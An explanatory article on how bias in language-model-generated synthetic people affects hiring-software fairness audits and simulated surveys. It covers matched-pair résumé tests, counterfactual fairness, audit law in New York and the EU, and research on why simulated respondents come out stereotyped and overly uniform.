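# Bias Inherited from AI-Generated People in Fairness Audits and Simulated Surveys

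## Synthetic subjects and the two kinds of study that use them

A synthetic subject is a person whom a language model writes or acts out for use in a study in place of a real one. Auditors feed these invented people to software to test whether it treats groups differently. Social scientists and market researchers ask them survey questions. In both kinds of study, the model learned about people from text that includes stereotypes, and faults in the people it invents can affect the findings. A study may report a bias that its own materials created, or miss one that exists.

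*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the Indian services arm of the staffing company ManpowerGroup built for software that ranks job candidates. A language model first writes a résumé with no name, age or other clue to who the candidate is. It then rewrites the résumé to add signals of identity, such as a woman's name or an older worker's age, under instructions to leave skills and experience alone. The ranking software scores both versions, and a drop in rank counts as evidence of bias.

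That inference holds only if the rewriting changed nothing else. Suppose the model also changes "led a team" to "supported a team" when it makes the candidate a woman. Ranking software that ignores sex would still place her lower, and the auditor would blame that software for a bias the model introduced.

### Models, prompts and personas

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but replacing "come" with "eat" reverses the order. The text a user supplies at the start is called the prompt.

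A persona is a description of a person that either goes into the prompt or comes out of the model. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a typical one in *Tastes without distinction*. They told the model that the year was 2012, gave it an age, race, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood, and asked which of 17 kinds of music it liked. Like any other text in a prompt, a persona makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. The model uses associations from its training text to fill in whatever the description leaves out.

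### Test inputs and stand-in respondents

In a fairness audit, the synthetic subject is an input to the evaluator, the system that scores, ranks or decides about people. The auditor wants to learn about the evaluator, and the model that writes the profiles (the generator) is only a tool. A simulated survey has no evaluator. The model generates the respondent's answers, which stand for those of a population. The capitals below mark the places where a model's bias can enter.

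```
Fairness audit
  instructions -> GENERATOR writes profiles -> EVALUATOR scores them
  -> auditor compares groups

Simulated survey
  personas -> MODEL PLAYS THE RESPONDENT -> answers
  -> researcher estimates what a population thinks
```

An audit tries to measure bias in the evaluator, so bias in the generator contaminates the result. A generator that writes women's careers differently from men's produces a gap in scores that doesn't come from the evaluator's bias. If the generator writes everyone's careers alike, the audit never tests the evaluator on the unusual careers it might misjudge. Yashwant and colleagues warn that an evaluator may also favour the style of résumés written by a model from its own family, and they recommend using a generator and an evaluator from different families.

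Simulated surveys are more vulnerable to stereotypes in synthetic subjects than fairness audits are. An audit compares two versions of one profile, so a stereotype in both partly cancels out, while in a survey it directly affects the estimate. When a model also writes the personas, the survey includes bias from that step as well as from the model that answers the questions.

### The correspondence audit

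ManpowerGroup's test copies the correspondence audit, which economists developed to test human employers. In such an audit, a researcher submits matched applications that differ only in the signal of a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that should not affect the decision) and compares the outcomes. Two such versions of one profile form a matched pair.

The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They based these on real résumés from two job-search sites, removing the names and contact details and swapping in local schools and employers to move Boston careers to Chicago and Chicago careers to Boston. They searched Massachusetts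 birth certificates for first names much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not identify as Black.

Each résumé was then randomly assigned a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a ratio of 1.50. Better credentials raised the callback rate for White-sounding names from 8.50% to 10.79%. For Black-sounding names, the rate rose from 6.19% to 6.70%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

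Bertrand and Mullainathan could make a causal claim because each résumé existed before it was randomly assigned a race. The text could therefore differ by race only by accident, and the researchers could check that it did not. When a model rewrites a résumé for a woman, the sex is part of its input and can influence the rest of the text. An auditor using model-written pairs therefore has to inspect them for differences that random assignment would have ruled out, except by accident.

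Other limits apply to every version of the design. It measures callbacks rather than job offers. Some employers may not notice a name or connect it with a race, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group. Employers may also infer social class from a name, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name.

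Later studies used the same design on a larger scale and then applied it to language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2022 field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. Gao and colleagues' own audit gave 24,024 pairs of profiles to each of fourteen language models and asked for a yes-or-no callback decision. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, of up to 3.01 points. The claim of a reversal between generations therefore depends on a single older model, and giving one-word answers about short structured profiles is quite different from how a commercial screening product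 works. But Gao and colleagues assembled the profiles from name lists and databases of schools and employers, without using a language model to write them, so bias in generated text cannot explain the gaps.

### Fairness to one person, and fairness between groups

A matched pair rests on a "what if" about an individual, and Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made that idea exact. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols:

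$$\Pr(D_a = d \mid x, a) = \Pr(D_{a'} = d \mid x, a)$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, $a'$ is some other value, and $x$ is everything else on record about the person. $D_a$ and $D_{a'}$ are the decisions the person would get under each value. Both also depend on background factors that nothing on record causes. The left side is the chance of decision $d$ for the person as they are, and the right side is the chance for the same person had the attribute been $a'$. The two must be equal for every possible decision and every other value of the attribute. To compute the right side, one infers the background factors from what is known about the person, sets the attribute to $a'$, and then recomputes everything the attribute influences.

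The last step does most of the work. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Change the driver's race in the formula and the likely colour of the car changes too, and with it the premium. The pricing is unfair even though the insurer never looked at race. (In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the calculation removes the unfairness, because the insurer can then separate a taste for red from aggression.)

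An ordinary matched pair changes the signal and holds the rest of the page fixed, including the parts that the attribute helped to shape. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose sex influences other features of the record, so switching that one entry does not describe the person who would have existed. Yashwant and colleagues treat the résumé pair as a direct realisation of the counterfactual, which overstates what the pair tests. A screener that marks down career breaks passes any matched-pair test in which both versions show the same break, yet it fails Kusner's criterion of counterfactual fairness if the candidate took the break because she is a woman and would not have taken it as a man. A matched pair measures how a decision responds to the signal itself. That is narrower than counterfactual fairness but much easier to test, because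 the auditor needs no model of how sex or race shapes a career.

Regulators mostly compare outcomes between groups. The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a system advances 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Advancing three more women would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80. The callback rates in the Boston and Chicago experiment, 6.45% and 9.65%, give a ratio of about 0.67.

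The same ratio measures different things on real and synthetic data. Among real applicants, it reflects both the system's behaviour and any differences in who applied and with what qualifications. Well-matched synthetic profiles remove those differences, so the ratio measures only the system's response to the signal.

### Silicon sampling

The survey use began with a proposal that Argyle and colleagues circulated in September 2022 and published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They argued that a model has many biases, each tied to a kind of person, rather than the single bias implied by critics who had long complained that such models reproduce prejudice. The right description of a person, they argued, will call up the matching bias. A persona of a strong Republican should produce what strong Republicans tend to say about Democrats,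 and a persona of a strong Democrat should produce what strong Democrats tend to say about Republicans.

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces when prompted with personas. Without correction, the answers reflect the people who write on the internet, who are not representative of voters. The proposed remedy was to take the personas from a representative survey, the American National Election Studies, and simulate one respondent for each real participant. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a personal background, the overall result depends on $P(V \mid B)$, how people with each background vote, and on $P(B)$, how common each background is. Taking backgrounds from the survey corrects $P(B)$, but $P(V \mid B)$ still comes from the model.

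Argyle and colleagues gave the name algorithmic fidelity to the degree to which a model's patterns of ideas, attitudes and social background mirror those in real groups. They set four criteria:

- readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones;
- readers can infer the persona's background from the answers;
- the answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content;
- the relations among ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data.

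They declined to set numerical thresholds and asked for repeated support across many data sources and groups.

In one test, GPT-3 personas listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Human judges guessed that a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the generated ones. Ma and colleagues recount a similar match in vote shares, with the simulated respondents giving Mitt Romney 39.1% of the 2012 vote, compared with 40.4% among the survey's real participants. But later researchers found that such agreement is often weaker at levels finer than whole-population averages.

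A survey simulation works only if the model ties sex, race and age to opinions and habits. In an audit, those ties spoil a matched pair, because the auditor wants to change the sex and nothing else. A model that simulates surveys well is therefore not necessarily good at generating matched pairs, and may be worse at it.

The proposal spread quickly. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, counted more than 1,300 citations of the original paper. Ma and colleagues name Qualtrics and Verasight among the survey firms that have begun to try out synthetic panels. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, reports hundreds of research papers and several sought-after startups but remains unconvinced, partly because people in the field shift between two aims, forecasting results and measuring opinion. A forecast of a ballot count can use any method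 that works, with or without talking to people. Measuring what people think requires some connection to those people, and it is not obvious what connects a simulated answer to them.

### Why researchers use them

The reason given most often for using synthetic subjects is that they save time and effort. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed most of a year because they were limited by the number of new job advertisements each week. In the ManpowerGroup design, 127 calls to language models produce, translate and annotate 60 résumés. Firms also retrain their matching systems often, and an audit describes only the version it tested, so an audit that takes months is out of date when it ends. Survey researchers have a similar motive, because simulated respondents do not tire. Ma and colleagues point out that researchers could ask them about individual artists or works, in questionnaires too long for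 most people to finish.

Privacy is another reason to use synthetic subjects, since a model-written résumé need not describe a real person. Real résumés identify their owners, so Bertrand and Mullainathan used only résumés more than six months old and moved each work history to another city.

Based on the numbers, I think the argument from small groups is the weakest, though it may be the most tempting.

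The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains a worked example with 2,571 applicants, of whom 17 are Native American women. The system selects seven of them, so their selection rate is 0.789 times that of White men, the group with the highest rate. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A generator can produce a thousand such applicants and remove the noise caused by the small sample. But when there are few real applicants, there is also little evidence for checking whether the generated résumés resemble those that Native American women write.

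### What the law accepts as audit data

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023). The auditor must calculate selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group above the median score instead of the selection rate. The rules set no minimum ratio and do not cover age or disability.

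These rules require an audit to use historical data, meaning data from actual use of the tool, which may come from several employers. An employer may rely on test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, as when it is about to use a tool for the first time. The rules define test data broadly as "data used to conduct a bias audit that is not historical data", so model-written résumés qualify. The published summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data came about. The rules do not require the test profiles to be realistic or the pairs to match.

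The EU's AI Act classes systems that rank candidates for vacancies as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, according to the European Commission's guidance. Fisher Phillips, in *What US Employers Need to Know About AI Hiring Bias Laws*, lists the resulting duties: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight. The Act also requires providers to look for and correct bias in their training, validation and testing data, but it does not prescribe a ratio or a correspondence audit. These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

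Article 4a of the same amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. One condition is that the task "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data", and a provider that wants to use real sensitive data must document why the alternatives would be inadequate. For sensitive data, the EU rule thus puts synthetic data ahead of real records, whereas New York's rules start from real records and allow test data when there are too few of them.

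## Why generated people come out stereotyped and alike

If a persona consists only of "Black woman, 45, Ohio", the model fills in her opinions, job and way of talking from its associations with those words. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the resulting people are more stereotyped and more alike than real people are. Some of these explanations hold up better than others, and separating two kinds of error makes them easier to judge.

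### Variance within groups and between groups

Simulated members of a group can be too much like one another, and simulated groups can be too far apart. A standard identity in statistics splits the spread of answers along the same line:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)]}_{\text{variance within groups}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid G])}_{\text{variance between groups}}$$

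Here $Y$ is a person's answer and $G$ is their group. The within-group term is the average spread of answers inside the groups, and the between-group term is the spread of the groups' averages. Flattening, the loss of variety among members of a group, makes the within-group term too small, while exaggerated differences between groups make the between-group term too large.

Imagine two groups of equal size answering a yes-or-no question, with 60% of one group and 40% of the other saying yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance inside each group is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, and group membership explains 4% of the total variance of 0.25. If a model correctly identifies the likelier answer in each group and every simulated member gives it, the variance inside each group falls to 0 and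 group membership explains 100% of the total.

| Share answering yes in each group | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people: 60% and 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Simulated: 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Real people: 70% and 60% | 0.225 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 |
| Simulated: 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both errors occur together in the first simulation. Group membership now explains all the variance in the answers, yet the topline (the result for the whole population) is still 50% and the total variance is correct. On a yes-or-no question, the topline determines the total variance, so when the topline is correct, exaggerating the gap between groups must reduce the variation within them.

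In the last two rows, both groups lean the same way, so giving the likeliest answer makes both unanimous and erases a real gap of ten points. The same rule can therefore exaggerate group differences on one question and understate them on the next. Real models are less extreme, but the example helps explain some conflicting results on newer models.

### Text about a group and text by its members

The best-known explanation of why simulated people sound stereotyped comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They point out that web text seldom records who wrote it. A blind person's post about mortgage rates probably doesn't mention blindness, so a model has no way to connect the post with blind people. Sentences that do contain the words "blind person" often come from sighted people writing about blindness, and a prompt that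 names the identity leads the model to draw on those sentences. The result is misportrayal, in which the model describes a group the way outsiders do. For example, GPT-4, speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, said that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border", which reflects a sighted person's idea of how blindness affects someone's politics.

The evidence that these distortions come from training text is indirect, because none of these studies traced a model's answer to particular training documents. Some of it comes from *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026), which compared eight models with real answers to 15 rounds of a large US opinion panel. When a persona combined two attributes, models tended to disregard race and religion even where these mattered most to real respondents. Before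 instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B disregarded race in favor of the other attribute 10.8 percentage points more often than the human data warranted. Instruction training changed that figure by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, so in at least these two models the distortion began in the original training on text.

### Training on likely text

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the cross-entropy loss used in training, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the token that came next in the training text. In their view, this rewards more likely text and discourages a wide range of answers.

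That argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose 60% of writers continue a passage with "yes" and 40% with "no". A model that gives "yes" the probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This loss is smallest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.67, and it rises to 1.85 at $q = 0.99$. Because overconfidence increases the loss, training pushes the model towards the real split.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) proved a formal version of this point in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a 60–40 split it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for a 90–10 split it is 0.82. A model's collision probability can't differ from the real population's by more than the square root of the model's excess loss, which is its loss above the lowest achievable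 on that population's answers. Only a model that has learned those answers badly can therefore be much too narrow or much too varied.

Their experiments on three social surveys fit the theorem. Before further training, three of four small models had a median collision probability 1.6 to 2.9 times that of real respondents. Changing a 60–40 split to 90–10 gives a ratio of about 1.6. After enough training on real survey answers, the ratio was close to 1 for all four models.

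Training a model to predict text teaches it the distribution of that text, which doesn't by itself make simulated people alike. But that distribution can misrepresent a group, because web text is not a sample of what the group's members would say if asked. Researchers can also introduce sameness when they generate answers. If the software always picks the most probable token, a 60–40 split between two one-token answers becomes 100–0, even when the model's probabilities are accurate.

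### An identity that bears on every question

People usually mention a fact about a speaker because it is relevant. A prompt with only "you are a Black woman" and a question may therefore suggest that race and sex should shape the answer, whatever the question is. Wang and colleagues call this essentialising, or treating an identity as a fixed trait that explains a person. In their tests, GPT-4 opened messages with "Hey sis" or "Oh, honey" when writing as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when writing as a White man. The models' answers also differed more between identities than even the answers of people imitating groups they didn't belong to.

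A little earlier, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced the first systematic measure of this effect. It defines a caricature by two conditions: a reader can tell the simulated person's text from a default person's, and the text exaggerates whatever sets the simulated person apart.

One study measured exaggeration by having GPT-4 write online comments for a persona on a topic, for an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and for the persona with no topic. It then scored the meaning of each persona's on-topic comment from 0 (like the unspecified person's comment) to 1 (like the persona's comment with no topic). Among 15 personas, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative ones scored highest. On "computers and electronics", the non-binary persona wrote about identity, while the unspecified person wrote about electronics. Broad topics such as health produced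 more caricature than specific ones. The score misses stereotypes when the comment stays on topic. For example, simulated women scored low even though GPT-4 had them enthusing about a new vacuum cleaner.

In more recent work, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that a persona with two attributes mostly behaves like a persona with one. They compared a model's errors on, say, Black Republicans with its errors on Black people and on Republicans separately. In 75% to 82% of comparisons, the errors for the combined persona were closer to those for one attribute than to the sum of both. In real subgroups, both identities influence opinion at nearly full strength, so their effects come close to adding up.

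Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). They built each simulated respondent from one of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and asked it 15 attitude questions. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. When the researchers withheld that attribute, the next one took over on 13 of the 15 questions. The model seems to rely on whatever cue the persona offers, which is why adding detail need not bring a simulated person closer to a real one. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) attributes the problem to the format itself, because a persona presents identity as fixed, while the importance of a real person's identity changes with the situation.

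### Later training and human preferences

Commercial models go through more training after learning from web text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, human raters or another model compare answers, and the developers raise the probability of the answers the raters prefer.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters are part of the problem, because people like familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* tests this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, "typical" meaning more probable according to a model without later training. If raters have this taste, the ideal result of preference training is

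$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the earlier model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the probability after preference training. $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. When two answers are equally useful, as two opinions might be, only the power $\gamma$, which is greater than 1, changes their relative probability. With an illustrative $\gamma = 5$, a 60–40 split becomes 88–12. The formula describes an ideal end point, so it can't show how much a particular model has narrowed.

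*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety the open model Olmo 3 lost at each stage of its training by comparing the meanings of repeated answers on 15 tasks. In a version trained to reason by imitating two other models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original variety, and preference training removed only another 4 percentage points. In a version trained on broader examples, the same two stages removed 38% and 23 points. Both versions kept little more than a third of their original variety, while versions that skipped both stages kept 93% on average.

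The evidence that later training as a whole narrows output is therefore strong. The role of preference training is less certain, because its effect depends on the data and on how much variety the previous stage left. Results were also mixed in a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which Skobelev and colleagues describe. Preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Neither experiment involved simulated members of real groups.

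Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) study a case closer to personas in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They trained three models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. The models followed that instruction less and less as training went on, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer expressed the other view. Refusal explains only a small part of the failure. Both supervised and preference methods had this effect. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the study shows how a model could lose the ability to play certain people, but does not estimate how much of that ability commercial models have lost.

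### The comparison with real insiders and outsiders

Wang and colleagues tested for misportrayal by having people do the same job as the models. They recruited 3,200 participants, 200 for each of 16 identities:

- Black, White and Asian people;
- women, men and non-binary people;
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men;
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z;
- people with ADD or ADHD, with impaired vision, and without disabilities.

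For each identity, 100 members of the group answered for themselves (the in-group) and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would (the out-group). In July and August 2023, the models GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B gave 100 answers per identity to each question.

All participants answered three questions in free text. One was about what it is like to have the identity in American society today, and the other two were about political views, on topics where survey data showed that the identity made the most difference. Participants in the race and gender groups also did more constrained tasks, either judging whether messages were toxic or rewriting complaints in a positive light. The researchers deleted identity words and used six measures to see whether each model's answers were closer to the out-group's imitations or to the in-group's own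 words. Four measures compared the texts and two compared positions on a five-point scale.

The question about life in America gave 24 comparisons per identity, from six measures and four models. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 of them for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. The toxicity and rewriting tasks showed no misportrayal effect, because the identity made very little difference to what either people or models wrote.

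The six measures are all calculated from the same answers, so a count of 23 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 independent confirmations, although chance alone would produce only a few. The test also depends on insiders and outsiders disagreeing, and for many identities their answers did not differ significantly. They differed most clearly for groups such as Black people and Black women, neither of which had a high count.

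To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues suggest that models misportray the groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White people rarely mention their own race, while other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it separately.

Flattening was much more consistent, with all four models giving less varied answers than real group members on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used three of the scale's five positions. Simulated non-binary people kept describing how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, whereas real participants brought up complications such as using both "he" and "they". Wizard Vicuna's answers also lacked variety, even though its developer had filtered moralising answers out of its training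 data, so safety training on such answers can't be the whole cause. One weakness of the scale results is that participants placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. The text comparisons don't depend on these placements and mostly agree with the scale results.

### Identity-coded names and higher temperature

If the problem is that labels lead a model to draw on text about a group, names might work better, because a name often appears with text its owner wrote. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names for each of four groups. For Black men and Black women, this usually moved the answers closer to what members of the group had written, though not all the way. Llama-2's answers for Black men were an exception. White-sounding names helped less.

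Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, confirmed the benefit on five newer open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. Self-descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", and when it presented the identity through an interview ("What gender do you identify as?") instead of an order to play a role. Larger models did not always do better, as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Some of the extra variety from using names may come from using more prompts, because the study spread each group's 100 answers over ten different names.

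Names can suggest race and sex, but a surname can't indicate that someone is blind or non-binary, and blind and non-binary people were among the groups that the 2023 models misportrayed most.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before it picks a token. At temperature $T$, each probability is raised to the power $1/T$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example, training sharpened a 60–40 split to 88–12. A temperature of 1.4 brings it back only to 81–19, and restoring the 60–40 split would take a temperature of 5. But temperature affects every token, including those that keep a sentence coherent, and at 1.4 GPT-4 was already producing nonsense words. Of the four measures of variety, only the count of unusual word sequences reached the human level, because the text had become incoherent. The answers were still less varied than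 people's on the other three.

Asking for several answers at once works better. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety when the prompt requests a set of responses with their probabilities. A researcher who only wants a wide range of reactions, for example to a new product, may not need demographic labels. In most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, short biographies full of personal detail ("i have a cat named george") produced a wider range of responses than race, gender or age did.

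### What newer models show

The four models of 2023 are long out of date. It is largely unknown whether their successors still resemble outsiders' imitations, because the studies of 2025 and 2026 compare simulated answers with surveys and test variety and group differences, but don't collect imitations.

The clearest sign that both errors persist comes from Suchecki and Florès, who used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The facts in the persona explained 19% of the variance in real Europeans' answers. The variance they explained in the models' answers was equal to 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Going by their other figures, the variance left over was about 27% of the human total for Gemini and 17% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 81% for people. Running the same persona again restored little of the missing variety. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous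 and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) finds the same combination in US politics, where party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance as among real respondents, while the spread within each party shrank.

Other results seem to conflict with each other. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that simulated differences between groups were typically only about a fifth as large as the real ones. On one question, real Black and White respondents were 17 points apart, but seven of eleven models put them within five points of each other.

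Generated people come out stereotyped and alike partly because models treat some identities differently from others. In GPT-4o-mini, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that naming a party or a gender moved answers almost twice as far from the national average as it should have, while naming a race moved them about the right distance on average. Another cause may be that models give each group's most likely answer, which widens the gap between two groups when their majorities disagree and closes it when they agree.

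How the model is asked probably matters too. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models state how 1,000 members of a group would split, and the simulated groups were more divided than real ones, the reverse of flattening. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also asked for whole distributions and found that models underestimated how much people with the same ideology agree. Models seem to spread their estimates across the possible answers when asked for a group's split, but tend to give the typical reply when asked to play one member.

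### Group differences that are real

Some differences between simulated groups are accurate. Republicans and Democrats disagree about immigration, and a simulation that gave them the same views would be wrong. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues' definition of caricature requires exaggeration as well as difference. Lutz and colleagues judge differences according to the task. They hold that survey answers should vary between groups as much as real opinions do, but that generated self-descriptions should not reveal race or gender, because there is little evidence that anyone could tell these from how real people describe themselves.

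For surveys, the size of a difference between groups matters, and only human data can establish it. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give two examples from GPT-4o-mini. On worry about paying bills, 22% of Americans earning over $100,000 would have to change their answers to match the general population. The model got the direction right but put the figure at 55%. On worry about jobs, the real figure for Hispanic respondents was 23%, but the model gave them exactly the same answers as everyone else. A reviewer checking for stereotypes might object to how little the model's high earners worry but would have no reason to notice its Hispanic respondents, although both results are wrong.

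The objection is weaker outside survey totals. A statement that is true of a group overall becomes false when it is applied to every member, as when a 60–40 split becomes 100–0. A simulated blind respondent might also choose the same immigration policy as real blind respondents but explain the choice by saying they can't see the border, and a multiple-choice survey would not record that explanation.

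For small groups, noise in the human data can also look like model error. A single round of a major US panel has only about thirty Black Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos first measured an error of 0.277 for Republican atheists, which seemed unusually high. Noise in the human sample accounted for 0.099 of it, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for more typical people.

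## Choosing how much of each profile the model writes

Researchers who create synthetic people have to decide where each attribute comes from. They can draw it from real data, have the model pick it from a list of options, or let the model write freely. Real data take effort to collect and never cover everything about a person. Free writing takes little effort and produces profiles that read like individuals, but it also leaves the most room for the stereotypes and sameness that models introduce.

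### Four tiers of persona

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as the model's share of the profile grows. They built four kinds of persona:

- Meta personas contain only age, sex, race and state. The researchers sampled these from US Census Bureau data on how the four attributes occur together, without using a language model.
- Objective tabular personas add facts such as income, education, occupation and health insurance. A model fills in a form, mostly by choosing from the Census Bureau's own categories.
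- Subjective tabular personas add a job description, personality scores, habits, religion, ideology and party.
- Descriptive personas are free prose, which a model writes from the meta persona alone. Li and colleagues say that companies generating personas on a large scale use this kind most.

Six open models wrote personas for 1,000 sampled people in each state, about a million in all. To simulate an opinion, the researchers gave a model one persona and one multiple-choice question. They told it to stay faithful to the persona and to avoid "overly politically correct views", then counted the answers. Rewording these instructions made no substantial difference.

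The clearest results come from simulations of US presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B was used both to generate the personas and to simulate their votes for 2024, the meta personas came closest to the real result. As the share of generated content grew, the simulated electorate moved further left, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same shift, although the models' training data presumably included those results.

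Part of the drift arises because the subjective form has fields for ideology and party. A persona listed as a Democrat is almost certain to vote Democratic, so the result at that tier depends heavily on how many Democrats the generator puts in each state.

The prose personas do not have to name a party, so Li and colleagues looked at their tone. A sentiment-analysis program rated personas with more generated detail as more positive and more subjective. Descriptions of people in Florida were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and showed little sign of hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that cheerful, emotional descriptions push the answers on social issues to one side. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by rewriting the same personas in a flatter tone.

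The drift went beyond voting. On 20 questions about climate, shopping, education, entertainment and technology, personas with more generated content leaned further towards an expensive green car over a cheap ordinary one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Nobody had put these questions to real people, so the answers show a shift without showing which tier was right. For 500 further questions on 15 topics, the researchers had real answers from surveys by the Pew Research Center. They scored each tier by

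$$\text{alignment} = 1 - W(\hat p, p)$$

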